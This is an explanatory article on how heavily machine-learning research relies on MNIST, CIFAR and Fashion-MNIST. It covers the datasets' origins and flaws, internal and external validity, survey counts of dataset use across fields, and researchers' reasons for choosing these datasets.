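# Reliance on MNIST, CIFAR and other standard datasets in testing machine-learning methods

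## What are MNIST and CIFAR, and how do they differ from data met in practice?

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are public collections of small labelled images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles, each 32 by 32 pixels. Researchers in machine learning, where programs learn skills from examples instead of hand-written rules, have long used one or both collections to check that a new method works and to compare it with older ones.

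MNIST and CIFAR-10 are *benchmark datasets*, which are public datasets with a fixed split into training and test data. Many papers report scores on them so that readers can compare methods. Both are quick to download, and almost any computer can handle experiments on them. They are also far tidier than most of the data that hospitals or factories collect, so it is unclear how well a good score on them predicts a method's worth elsewhere.

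### How a classifier gets its score

The task in both datasets is to name the category an image belongs to. A program that does this is called a classifier, and the categories are its classes. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, programs whose output depends on many adjustable weights. During training, the network outputs a guess for a labelled image, and the training algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the guess closer to the label. The algorithm usually goes through the whole training set many times.

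A large network can memorise its training images outright, so a high score on those images proves very little. Researchers therefore hold some labelled images back as a *test set*, which serves only to measure performance. Sebastian Raschka, in a tutorial on model evaluation, reduces the procedure to three steps: train the model on the training data, predict the labels of the test set, and count the wrong predictions. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the count as an average:

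$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of test images, $x_i$ is the $i$-th image, $y_i$ is its label and $f$ is the classifier. For ordinary accuracy, $\ell$ equals 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right, so $\hat{R}(f)$ is the share of test images that the classifier gets wrong. The quantity of interest is the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, which is the average of $\ell$ over every image that the same source could supply.

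The measured share is a sound estimate of the expected error if the test images played no part in building the classifier, are independent draws from one unchanging source, and are numerous enough. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, calculate that an error rate near 1%, measured on 10,000 images, has a margin of about 0.2 percentage points either way, or 100 mistakes give or take 20. Meeting these conditions does not make the estimate valid for images from any other source.

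A benchmark turns this procedure into a contest. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, it consists of a prediction problem, a standard dataset split in two, a scoring rule and a public leaderboard. They trace the format to DARPA, the US military's research agency, which adopted it in the late 1980s to find out whether the projects it funded were making progress, after grand promises about machine translation and object recognition had gone largely unmet. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the working rules: researchers may do anything with the training set, and the test set is for ranking models. A *ranking* is the order of methods from best to worst on a given dataset.

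### MNIST

MNIST began as two sets of handwritten digits collected by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST intended the digits from Census Bureau employees for training and those from high-school students for testing. The employees wrote much more neatly, and systems that misread fewer than 1% of their digits misread about 10% of the students'.

LeCun, Cortes and Burges argue in *The MNIST Database* that the result of a learning experiment should not depend on which part of the data is used for the test, so they mixed digits from two groups of writers. Each group supplied half of the training digits and half of the test digits, and no writer appears in both sets. This was sensible for measuring how well a method learns, but it removed the problem a census office would actually have had, of reading one group's handwriting with a machine trained on another's.

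The creators then scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, which turned the hard black edges grey, and centred it by its centre of mass in a frame of 28 by 28 pixels. Each image therefore shows a single digit, at a standard size, on a blank background. The training set has 60,000 images. The test set originally had 60,000 as well, but the creators distributed only 10,000 of them, possibly because more would have been too many for the computers of 1994. The rest were lost until Yadav and Bottou reconstructed them.

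Yadav and Bottou traced the MNIST test digits to their writers and found that the official description has the two halves reversed. It says the first 5,000 images are the cleaner and easier half, taken from the census workers, but students wrote the first 5,001 and just 48 census employees wrote the remaining 4,999. Those 4,999 are so clean that any method makes few errors on them, so differences between methods come mostly from the other half of the test set. A rounding error also leaves the average digit half a pixel off centre. A classifier trained on correctly centred digits does substantially worse on the official test set because its training data lacked this offset.

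MNIST scores have risen about as far as they can. In the list of results kept by LeCun and colleagues, error rates fall from 12% for a simple linear classifier to 0.8% for a convolutional network (a neural network that scans an image with small filters) in 1998, and to 0.23% for a committee of 35 such networks in 2012. In *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition*, An, Lee and colleagues (2020) reached 99.91% accuracy, or nine mistakes in 10,000, by letting several plain networks vote. When nearly every method scores this close to the maximum, the scores carry little information, a problem known as a *ceiling effect*. *Tensor-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) describes MNIST as having become a basic sanity check.

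### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton built the two CIFAR datasets from a much larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. Researchers at MIT and New York University had made that collection by entering some 75,000 nouns into image search engines over eight months and saving the results. They lacked the disk space for full-size pictures, so they shrank each one to 32 by 32 pixels as it arrived, which caused the blurriness CIFAR is known for.

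MIT took the parent collection offline in 2020 because systems trained on it learned to describe people in racist and misogynistic terms, as The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020) reported. CIFAR stayed in use. Its creators had made their own labels because the search engines' nouns were unreliable.

CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 6,000 images each, split into 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, and they do not overlap. Krizhevsky explains on the datasets' home page that "automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. A classifier on a motorway camera would have to deal with pickup trucks too. CIFAR-100 has the same total number of images in 100 classes, with 500 training and 100 test images per class, and sorts the classes into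 20 groups such as aquatic mammals (beaver, dolphin, otter, seal, whale). Mushrooms are grouped with fruit and vegetables, which Krizhevsky acknowledges is inaccurate.

The baseline network on the same page got 18% of the CIFAR-10 test images wrong, or 11% when its training included altered copies of the images. The review *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) gives 99.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 94.55% on CIFAR-100 for a vision transformer, a newer type of network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another. That network had first been trained on a very large image collection, and CIFAR was used only for the final adjustment. *AdapterTune* (2026) shows how much such earlier training can contribute. Freezing an already trained vision transformer and training only a new output layer, about 0.1% of the weights, gave 94.8% on CIFAR-10. Training 0.9% of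 the weights raised the score to 98.9%, with 91.2% on CIFAR-100. A high CIFAR-10 score may now depend more on a network's earlier training than on the method being tested.

### Fashion-MNIST

By 2017, complaints that MNIST was too easy were common enough for the online clothing shop Zalando to offer a replacement. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) uses the same file format as the original and has the same number of images, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The images are also grey, 28 by 28 pixels, and divided into ten classes, so a researcher can switch by changing only the address from which a program fetches the data. The classes are types of clothing, shoes and bags, with 7,000 images each. Zalando's fashion experts assigned the labels and a separate team reviewed them.

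Fashion-MNIST is harder than MNIST. Xiao and colleagues ran the same classifiers on both datasets, and a support vector machine, a standard method from before the deep-learning era, scored 97.3% on MNIST and 89.7% on Fashion-MNIST. Common convolutional networks reach about 92% to 93% on Fashion-MNIST, according to results collected in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026). The best published score was near 97% in 2020, which leaves some room for improvement.

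Fashion-MNIST is harder than MNIST, but its images are just as tidy and probably no more realistic. The source photographs were professional studio shots of 762 by 1,000 pixels against a light grey background. Xiao and colleagues started from thumbnails of these, trimmed the margins, skipped rows and columns until the longest side measured 28 pixels, sharpened the result, inverted it and discarded the colour. They also left out all white products, which showed up poorly against the background, although a shop sorting its own stock would need to include them.

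MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 are all still in ordinary use. *Classical SU(2) Models Match or Exceed Shallow Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026) compares conventional and quantum models on these three datasets, which it uses as tests of increasing difficulty. It draws an equal number of examples from every class to make the balance even stricter.

### Set against practical data

Practical data varies widely, and some of it is close to the benchmarks. MNIST itself came from forms that people had filled in, and LeCun and colleagues recommended it as real-world data that needed little preparation. Reading the amounts on bank cheques is rather like classifying MNIST digits.

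Chest X-rays differ even more from MNIST and CIFAR. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how the makers of ChestX-ray14, a large public collection, extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports and did not verify them image by image. Some images are labelled with a disease that doctors had already treated when the image was taken. Patients and machines also vary from place to place. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 survey papers on how evaluation in machine learning goes wrong, notes that models for diagnosing pneumonia may not carry over from one hospital to the next because of this variation.

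| Property | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR | Data met in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 28 × 28 grey or 32 × 32 colour | Often hundreds or thousands of pixels a side |
| Classes | 10 or 100, of equal or nearly equal size | Any number, some much rarer than others; important subtypes may have no label |
| Labels | One per image, mostly correct | Often extracted by software or supplied by crowd workers, with more mistakes |
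| Source of images | Two groups of writers, one shop's studio, or web searches from one period | Many devices, sites and populations |
| Change over time | None | New equipment, new products, different people |

The entry "mostly correct" needs a small qualification because *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* documents wrong labels in well-known test sets, including CIFAR-10's. The right-hand column describes only a tendency. For example, a camera fixed above a conveyor belt may well produce more uniform pictures than those in CIFAR-10.

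The *realism gap* is the difference between the data researchers test a method on and the data it would meet in use, together with the error in judgement that results. Benchmark scores rose steadily for a decade, yet deployed systems still have trouble with robustness and reliability. In *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Miller (2022) sees this contrast as a symptom of the realism gap.

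### Internal and external validity

A benchmark score can mislead in two separate ways, which arguments about MNIST and CIFAR often confuse. To separate them, Liao and colleagues distinguish a learning problem from a task. A learning problem consists of a dataset and a scoring rule, such as the CIFAR-10 images and accuracy. A task can be stated without any dataset, such as "classify images" or "tell dogs from cats". MNIST and CIFAR-10 are two learning problems used to represent the task of image classification, and they represent different parts of it.

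A score has *internal validity* if it is a sound measurement on the dataset itself. Liao and colleagues sort the failures into differing implementations of supposedly the same method, errors in building the test set, overuse of the test set, and comparison with weak or badly tuned competing methods.

CIFAR-100 has a badly built test set. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found that 10% of CIFAR-100 test images and 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images have a near-copy in the training set. (Benjamin Recht and colleagues had earlier put the CIFAR-10 figure at 8%, so the count presumably depends on how alike two pictures have to be.) A network that has memorised its training images can classify these test images correctly without having learned anything that generalises, and larger networks memorise more. Liao and colleagues report that performance fell by as much as 14% in relative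 terms when the copies were removed. The original scores were therefore misleading even as a measure of performance on CIFAR-100 itself.

*External validity* is the extent to which a conclusion drawn on one dataset holds on others. A conclusion can lack it even when the calculations are correct. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined classifiers that detect a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray. Most of the positive images in the dataset showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, so a classifier could do well by detecting the tube. But patients with a drain have already been diagnosed. A warning would matter for patients without one, and on them performance was far worse than the overall score suggested; Liao and colleagues put the drop at over 20%.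 New images from the same archive would not have exposed the fault, because they would have included many drains too.

Not every hidden subgroup matters this much. In a second dataset, of bone X-rays, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found similar unevenness but judged it unlikely to affect patients. The size of a realism gap depends on the classifier's intended use, so inspecting the dataset alone cannot reveal it. Freiesleben and Zezulka express this as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$. The measured performance $M$ of a set of models $F$ supports a wider inference $I$ only with further assumptions $A$, which need separate justification.

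Running the same methods on a second dataset is a partial check on whether results carry over. Liao and colleagues give the example of ResNet, a network design with shortcut connections between layers, which outperformed the older VGG design both on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and on CIFAR-10. Progress on one dataset may carry over to another in full, carry over at first and then level off, or bear no relation to it. The researchers expect more transfer between closely related tasks, which would make CIFAR-10 a better guide to other photographs of dogs and trucks than to X-rays. They add that the relationships between datasets are not yet well understood.

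## How many studies test only on a few standard datasets?

Testing on a second dataset partly checks whether a result carries over to other data. No available study measures how often researchers do this across machine learning as a whole. The evidence consists of reviews that each cover one research topic, usually a few dozen papers, and two large studies of a public catalogue of papers.

The answer also depends on what a survey counts. The complaint about toy data applies to papers that used only MNIST, or only MNIST and its close relatives. If a paper also used ImageNet and a set of hospital scans, the MNIST result does no harm. In a sample of 50 papers on protecting federated learning from sabotage, 35 used MNIST, but only six used no other dataset.

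### Defences for federated learning

Federated learning trains one shared model without pooling anyone's data. Each participant, such as a phone, hospital or bank, trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. A dishonest participant can spoil the shared model by sending a corrupted update, an attack known as poisoning. Researchers have proposed many defences, and a common approach is to discard updates that look unusual compared with the rest or reduce their influence.

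Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, surveyed 50 of these defences. They recorded which datasets each defence was tested on, how the data was divided among participants, and what kind of results were reported. They put MNIST's share at about 30% and that of FEMNIST, a more realistic alternative, at 20%.

FEMNIST contains 671,585 grey images of handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes, from 3,400 writers. Each writer serves as one participant, so participants differ as real people do. MNIST has no such division, so researchers have to invent participants by splitting its 70,000 images among, say, 100 of them. Around half of the surveyed papers used data that was *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), which in practice means assigning the images at random so that every participant holds much the same mix. Real participants rarely hold such similar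 data, and Khan and colleagues point to earlier work showing that poisoning is easier to defend against when they do. Honest updates then look much alike, which presumably makes a corrupted one easier to spot.

Only two of the 50 papers (4%) gave results for individual participants. The others reported a single overall accuracy, which can be high even when the model performs poorly for some of the people whose data it was trained on.

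The 30% figure for MNIST needs care because Khan and colleagues make three statements about the dataset's use that cannot all be right. They write in the abstract that around 30% of the works "solely" use MNIST, in the introduction that "most works" use it, and in the body that it constitutes 30% of the works, without the word "solely".

An appendix lists the datasets used in each of the 50 papers. MNIST appears in 35 (70%) and is the only dataset in six (12%). So "most works" is correct, but "30% solely" is more than double the actual share. The six references cited for the 30% in the body seem to come from the same mix-up. The appendix lists five of them with MNIST alone and does not include the sixth.

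It is unclear where the 30% came from. The appendix contains about 130 dataset entries, and MNIST accounts for 27% of them, so the figure may be a share of all dataset uses rather than of papers. But FEMNIST would then come to 10%, and Khan and colleagues give 20%. Counted by papers, FEMNIST comes to 26%, so neither reading reproduces both numbers. Khan and colleagues also remark on an exclusive reliance on image datasets, although 20 of the 50 papers listed use text, sensor readings or tabular records such as loan applications. The appendix is the better evidence, since anyone can check it paper by paper.

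In 19 of the 50 papers (38%), every dataset listed is MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. This count is more useful than one of MNIST alone, because a paper that adds Fashion-MNIST, another small, tidy image dataset, does not broaden its testing much. It is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring how often studies in this field test only on standard datasets.

The six MNIST-only papers date from 2018 to 2021. Three of them also distributed the digits at random, which is about the easiest test in the field. None of the papers from 2022 or 2023 relied on MNIST alone, but the sample has only about ten papers from those years, so this could easily be chance.

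Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe a similar picture in a newer review, *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*. They searched the literature from 2017 to 2026 and call CIFAR-10 and MNIST "foundational", with Fashion-MNIST on the rise. Most studies, they report, try only one way of making the participants differ, usually a simple one. Their discussion gives no figure for papers that use these datasets alone. They also favoured influential, highly cited papers, which tend to be older, so the review may underrepresent recent changes in practice.

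### Counts in other fields

In an earlier count from software engineering, *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs* (Sherin, Khan and Iqbal, 2019) reviewed methods for finding faults in machine-learning programs. The review started with 1,654 papers and kept 37, of which 35 reported experiments. MNIST was the most popular dataset, used in 11 of the 35. Four used CIFAR and another four used driving data from the online school Udacity.

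Sherin and colleagues list the papers behind each count. Their lists show that three of the 35 papers (9%) used only MNIST and another three used only MNIST and CIFAR. Together, these six make up 17% of the papers. Some of the 35 dealt with tabular data, such as measurements of iris flowers or records of liver patients, for which MNIST would have been no use. The share of MNIST among the papers on images must therefore be higher than the overall 31%.

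Reviews do not always make clear what total their percentages are based on. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 56 papers on image augmentation, the practice of making altered copies of images by rotating, blurring or mixing them. It gives shares of 18.56% for ImageNet-1K, the standard version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, 11.34% for CIFAR-100 and 10.31% for CIFAR-10. These cannot all be shares of the 56 papers, because no whole number out of 56 comes to 18.56%. They are probably shares of 97 dataset uses, since 18, 11 and 10 out of 97 match the three figures exactly. If so, about 32% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, 20% used CIFAR-100 and 18% used CIFAR-10, much more than the printed percentages suggest.

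In *Image Classification with Small Datasets* (2022), a review of methods that learn from few examples, CIFAR-10's share of articles is much larger than its share of dataset uses. CIFAR-10 occurred 14 times, ImageNet seven times and CIFAR-100 five times. About half of the articles experimented on CIFAR-10. The three datasets together made up only about 40% of dataset uses, which puts CIFAR-10's own share at a little over a fifth. Quoting only one of these shares could therefore play the reliance on CIFAR-10 up or down.

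Most of the work in that review used custom, cut-down versions of the standard datasets. Two papers that both list CIFAR-10 may therefore have used different training images, which makes their scores harder to compare.

MNIST is less dominant in research on visualisation tools, which help people to see what a model has learned and where it goes wrong. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (2023), a review of such tools, found that nine papers used ImageNet (17%), seven used CIFAR-10 (13%) and six used MNIST (11.5%). Some researchers in this field commented that MNIST was so simple that they learned little from it about diagnosing or improving a model.

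*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) analysed all 88 papers on attacking and defending machine-learning systems from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Because it included every paper on the subject, its count does not depend on a judgment about which papers were important. It found that 63% of the papers concerned images or video and 80% ran their experiments on "benchmarks". That word covers far more than MNIST and CIFAR, so 80% is only an upper limit on the share of papers that relied on those small datasets.

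The table lists the two counts separately. A dash marks a figure that is missing or cannot be calculated from the published numbers.

| Survey | Field | Years | Papers counted | Used the dataset | Used nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Defences for federated learning | 2016–2023 | 50 | MNIST 70%, CIFAR-10 56%, FEMNIST 26% | MNIST 12%; MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR 38% |
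| Sherin and colleagues | Testing of machine-learning programs | To January 2019 | 35 | MNIST 31%, CIFAR 11% | MNIST 9%; MNIST and CIFAR 17% |
| *Image Classification with Small Datasets* | Learning from few images | To 2022 | About 28 | CIFAR-10 about 50% | – |
| De Silva and colleagues | Image augmentation | 2020–2025 | 56 | CIFAR-100 probably 20%, CIFAR-10 probably 18% | – |
| *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* | Visualisation tools | To 2023 | About 52 | CIFAR-10 13%, MNIST 11.5% | – |
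| Apruzzese and colleagues | Security of machine learning | 2019–2021 | 88 | Benchmarks of any kind 80% | – |
| Raj and colleagues | Robustness of federated learning | 2017–2026 | – | CIFAR-10 and MNIST "foundational" | – |

The share of papers that used MNIST ranges from under an eighth in visualisation to 70% in federated defences, so no single figure gives the rate for machine learning as a whole. The two figures for papers that used only MNIST are much closer, at 9% (three papers) and 12% (six papers), but with so few papers the agreement may be chance.

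### Concentration across the whole field

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) tried to measure whether research in general is crowding onto a few datasets, which topic reviews cannot show. Their data came from Papers With Code, an online catalogue that linked papers to the datasets they used, with entries added by volunteers and by software that searched the literature. They sorted the papers by task, such as sentiment analysis or face recognition, and treated the researchers working on each task as a community. After cleaning, the data covered 133 communities, 26,691 papers and 2,063 datasets. The papers had used these datasets 49,008 times, an average of about 1.8 uses per paper.

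To put a number on concentration they borrowed the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. Here the datasets take the place of people, and the number of times that papers used a dataset takes the place of its income:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_i - x_j|}{2n \sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j}$$

Here $n$ is the number of datasets in a community and $x_i$ is the number of uses of the $i$-th one. The numerator adds up the differences in use between all pairs of datasets, counting each pair twice. If papers use every dataset equally often, $G$ is 0. The more use is concentrated on one dataset, the closer $G$ comes to 1.

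If a community uses three datasets 8, 1 and 1 times, the differences between the pairs are 7, 7 and 0. These add up to 14, or 28 when each pair counts twice. The denominator is 2 × 3 × 10 = 60, so $G$ is 28/60, or about 0.47.

That looks low for such a lopsided case because the formula's maximum is well below 1 when there are few datasets. Even if all ten uses went to one dataset and none to the other two, $G$ would be only 0.67. Koch and colleagues therefore multiply by $n/(n-1)$, which is 3/2 here. This raises the example's value to 0.70 and the value for complete dominance to 1. The corrected value is the average difference in number of uses between two different datasets, divided by twice the average number of uses.

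By 2020, the median community had a Gini coefficient of 0.60 for dataset use. In such a community, the average difference in number of uses between two datasets is 1.2 times the average number of uses per dataset. Koch and colleagues cite World Bank Gini coefficients for income that range from about 0.25 in Slovenia to 0.63 in South Africa, so dataset use in the median community was about as unequal as income in South Africa.

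Concentration was also increasing. Koch and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the yearly figures, adjusting for each community's size and age and for lasting differences between communities. They estimated that concentration rose by 0.113 from 2015 to 2020. Computer vision did not differ significantly from the sample as a whole. The trend was weaker in language research, and the result there is uncertain because concentration rose in some versions of the model and fell in others.

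Many of the popular datasets were also borrowed from other tasks. In at least half of the vision communities, borrowed datasets made up 71.9% or more of dataset use, while the corresponding figure for language communities was 27.4%. In image generation, an extreme case, only 7.49% of papers evaluated on a dataset made for that task. Koch and colleagues note that borrowing is not wrong in itself. It does mean, however, that researchers often choose a dataset more because it is well known than because it suits the task.

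In the median vision community, researchers had created 53.3% of the datasets in circulation specifically for their task, but they still used datasets imported from other tasks more. So a shortage of alternatives does not explain this.

The Gini coefficient is an imperfect measure of narrow testing because it reflects how unevenly papers use the available datasets but not how many datasets there are. If every paper in a community used the same two datasets and no others, the coefficient would be zero, even though the testing would be very narrow.

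The other weakness is that the coefficient can rise because researchers publish new datasets that few others use. Suppose a community's three datasets have 80, 10 and 10 uses, which again gives a corrected value of 0.70. If researchers add ten datasets with one use each and the old counts stay the same, the coefficient rises to 0.84. Communities do keep producing little-used datasets, so these may account for some of the measured rise over time. Koch and colleagues left out datasets that only their creators had used, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

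Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, found the same lopsidedness with a simpler measure. They ranked datasets by the number of papers that used them. Among datasets with their first results in 2018, the top 22% in language and the top 21% in vision accounted for half of the use. Among datasets of all ages, the top 10% in language and the top 5% in vision accounted for half.

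The first pair of figures is probably fairer, because older datasets have had more time to gain users, and a comparison across all ages mixes popularity with age. Even among datasets that started in the same year, a fifth attracted as much use as the other four fifths. Many benchmarks were little used. Of the 3,765 that Ott and colleagues examined, only about half had results from three or more points in time.

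Ott and colleagues also worked from Papers With Code, so their findings do not independently confirm those of Koch and colleagues. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent count that does not depend on that catalogue. It covers 517 papers on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products to customers. These papers used 270 datasets a total of 1,497 times. A few datasets dominated, and 46.1% appeared in only one paper each. Roughly a quarter of all uses involved films, most notably the MovieLens collections of film ratings.

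Most studies of federated recommendation rely on MovieLens, which was not designed for that purpose, much as studies of defences against poisoning rely on MNIST. The reliance on familiar datasets evidently extends beyond image research.

The average paper in this sample used 2.9 datasets, so a few datasets can dominate a field even while most of its researchers test on several. The number of datasets in a paper bears directly on whether its result has been checked on other data, while the field's concentration does not. The 2.9 average may be somewhat high, because Mancino and colleagues counted different versions of a dataset separately. A paper that used two sizes of MovieLens, for example, counts as having used two datasets.

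### How well the surveys support a general rate

Most of these surveys favour prominent work and so under-represent ordinary papers, which make up most of the literature. Khan and colleagues describe their 50 papers as "top-tier", although several are preprints or workshop papers. Mancino and colleagues found their 517 papers through 11 well-cited surveys, and about 75% of these papers appeared in highly ranked conferences or journals. Ordinary papers might rely more heavily on small datasets, since their authors often have less computing power, but these surveys do not test this.

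The samples are also small. Six of the 50 papers on federated defences tested only on MNIST. If the 50 were a random sample, that count would be compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 24%. Because they were not chosen at random, the uncertainty is larger.

Some reviews of dataset use can be mistaken for counts of prevalence. *Standardness Clouds Meaning* (2024) examined 15 papers that used MNIST and 15 that used 20 Newsgroups, a standard text collection, to see how well researchers justified the choice. Every paper was selected because it used one of the two, so the review cannot show how common either is. The reviewers took the top results from Google Scholar and acknowledge that others could not replicate the selection.

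The large catalogue studies have a different difficulty, which is telling whether a paper used a dataset or only mentioned it. Papers With Code linked a paper to a dataset if the dataset's name occurred several times in the text, even if the paper only discussed it. Koch and colleagues therefore discarded every link where the paper and the dataset had no task in common. This must have removed many false links, but an image classification paper that only discusses CIFAR-10 at length would still be linked to it.

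Citation counts would be a poor measure of how many studies test on a dataset. Ott and colleagues picked 20 datasets at random and collected the 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them. They read 365 of the citing papers and found that only a small fraction reported any result on the dataset they cited. Many of a highly cited dataset's citations may come from introductions and lists of related work.

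The same exercise gave an estimate of how complete the catalogue was. Fourteen of the 365 papers had set a new record on one of the datasets, which suggests about 291 such papers in the full collection. Papers With Code listed 95, or roughly a third. Because the estimate is based on only 14 papers, the true coverage could be anywhere from about 20% to 55%. Koch and colleagues concluded from their own checks that the missing papers were mostly of low impact, so the catalogue favours prominent work, as the smaller surveys do.

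Inconsistent or incomplete dataset names also make counting harder. Sherin and colleagues' list of datasets has two papers under ImageNet and one under "ISLVRC", almost certainly a misspelling of ILSVRC, the competition that made ImageNet famous. Mancino and colleagues had to create an entry called "MovieLens" for papers that did not specify the version. Such errors hardly matter in a large catalogue, but in a sample of 35 papers, a single error can change a percentage by about three points.

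None of the surveys above gives a separate count for out-of-distribution detection (recognising inputs unlike anything in the training data), machine unlearning (removing the influence of particular training examples from a finished model), continual learning (training on a succession of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones) or active learning (letting a program choose which examples people should label). For defences against backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), these surveys name the datasets only within federated learning. The security survey by Apruzzese and colleagues covers backdoors more widely, but its 80% figure for benchmarks combines them with other attacks. Applying the 9% or the 12% to any of these areas would therefore be a guess.

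There is no great technical obstacle to a better estimate. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022), a study of which performance measures researchers report and whether they give error bars, sampled 200 papers from leading conferences on language, vision and medical imaging, with a fixed number from each conference and year. A random sample of 200 would estimate a share near 10% to within about four percentage points. Researchers would need to record every dataset in every paper, as Khan and colleagues did in their appendix, and note which results supported the main argument and which were only a first check.

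## Why do researchers keep using them?

Much of the appeal of MNIST and CIFAR is convenience. CIFAR-10 is free to download, experiments on it finish in minutes, and researchers can compare their results with a long list of published scores. Reviewers know the dataset, and so do most people who have taken a course in machine learning. Some of these are good scientific reasons, but others would also keep a bad dataset in use.

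Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2025), in *How small is big enough?*, studied CIFAR-10's popularity by interviewing seven people, surveying researchers who had used the CIFAR datasets, and modelling the citations of 28,393 papers from 2010 to 2022. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which the datasets are named after, helped fund the study. Geuna is a fellow there, and five of the seven interviewees also had links to the institute.

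### What CIFAR users say

For the survey, the researchers found 6,060 papers that mentioned the CIFAR datasets and working author email addresses for 3,033 of them. They received 295 complete responses, a response rate of just under 10%. Around 90% of respondents rated availability as a very or extremely important reason for choosing CIFAR-10, and about as many said the same of comparability with other work. Label quality received that rating from 72% of respondents, and the number of images from 66%.

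The questionnaire asked respondents to rate a fixed list of reasons that did not include reviewers' demands, habit or the cost of computing, so the high ratings for availability and comparability do not show that the omitted reasons matter less.

Some 76% of respondents also called CIFAR very or extremely important for the development of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. But the survey included only people who had published with CIFAR, so it left out those who avoid it. According to an appendix to the 2024 preprint by Souza and colleagues, none of the respondents' papers appeared before 2016. Programs were already outperforming people on CIFAR-10 by then, so many respondents were probably judging its early importance from secondhand accounts.

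Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, recalled in an interview that CIFAR-10 was much harder than MNIST but about the same size, so his group could keep using the same kinds of network. Rob Fergus, who helped create the collection of tiny images from which the CIFAR datasets were drawn, told interviewers that ImageNet was too big for quick experiments. Bengio thought CIFAR-100 caught on less because it divides the same number of images as CIFAR-10 among 100 classes, which lowers accuracy.

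### Low computing cost

Training a good MNIST classifier takes a few dozen lines of code and less than a minute, according to *Scaling Down Deep Learning with MNIST-1D* (Greydanus, 2020). Researchers still take advantage of this. *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (2026) trained one small network on MNIST and another to reverse sequences of symbols, and all its experiments ran in minutes to hours on a single ordinary processor or graphics processor (GPU).

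Training on CIFAR-10 takes nearly as little computing as training on MNIST. Jordan's *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) describes a program that reaches roughly human accuracy in that time on an A100, a powerful data-centre GPU. The last winner of a Stanford speed competition, which ended in 2020, needed the equivalent of about 32 seconds on the same chip.

Fergus remarks that every student can run CIFAR-10 on a laptop, "more or less". That is a better guide than either of the figures Souza and colleagues give for reaching 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary research laptop. They give about 10 seconds in their text, citing Jordan, and 230 days in their table. Jordan used an A100 rather than a laptop, so his result does not establish the 10 seconds. But it makes 230 days look absurd, since even a machine 100 times slower than an A100 would need only about five and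 a half minutes.

A shortage of computing power explains why university researchers don't run very large experiments better than it explains why a paper would test only on MNIST. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for renting more online. Four GPUs are too few to train the largest modern models, but far more than MNIST or CIFAR-10 requires.

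Queues and deadlines may explain some of those papers. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes how researchers commonly try a new method on their own GPU, then move to machines shared by the department or university, and then to outside clusters for the largest runs. Participants complained that sharing machines is hard before conference deadlines, and that big jobs can wait in the campus queue so long that they never run. A team in that position may have only its small experiment finished when the paper is due.

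### Comparison, reviewers and teaching

Methods are easiest to compare when everyone tests them on the same data. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academics, gives this as the idea behind shared benchmarks, although it warns against trusting small improvements on them. Researchers compare a new method with baselines, the scores of existing methods that it should beat. For CIFAR-10, these scores are already published, usually by the people who invented the methods and had a strong incentive to tune them well. On an unfamiliar dataset, researchers have to run each existing method themselves, and readers may suspect that they tuned their own method more carefully.

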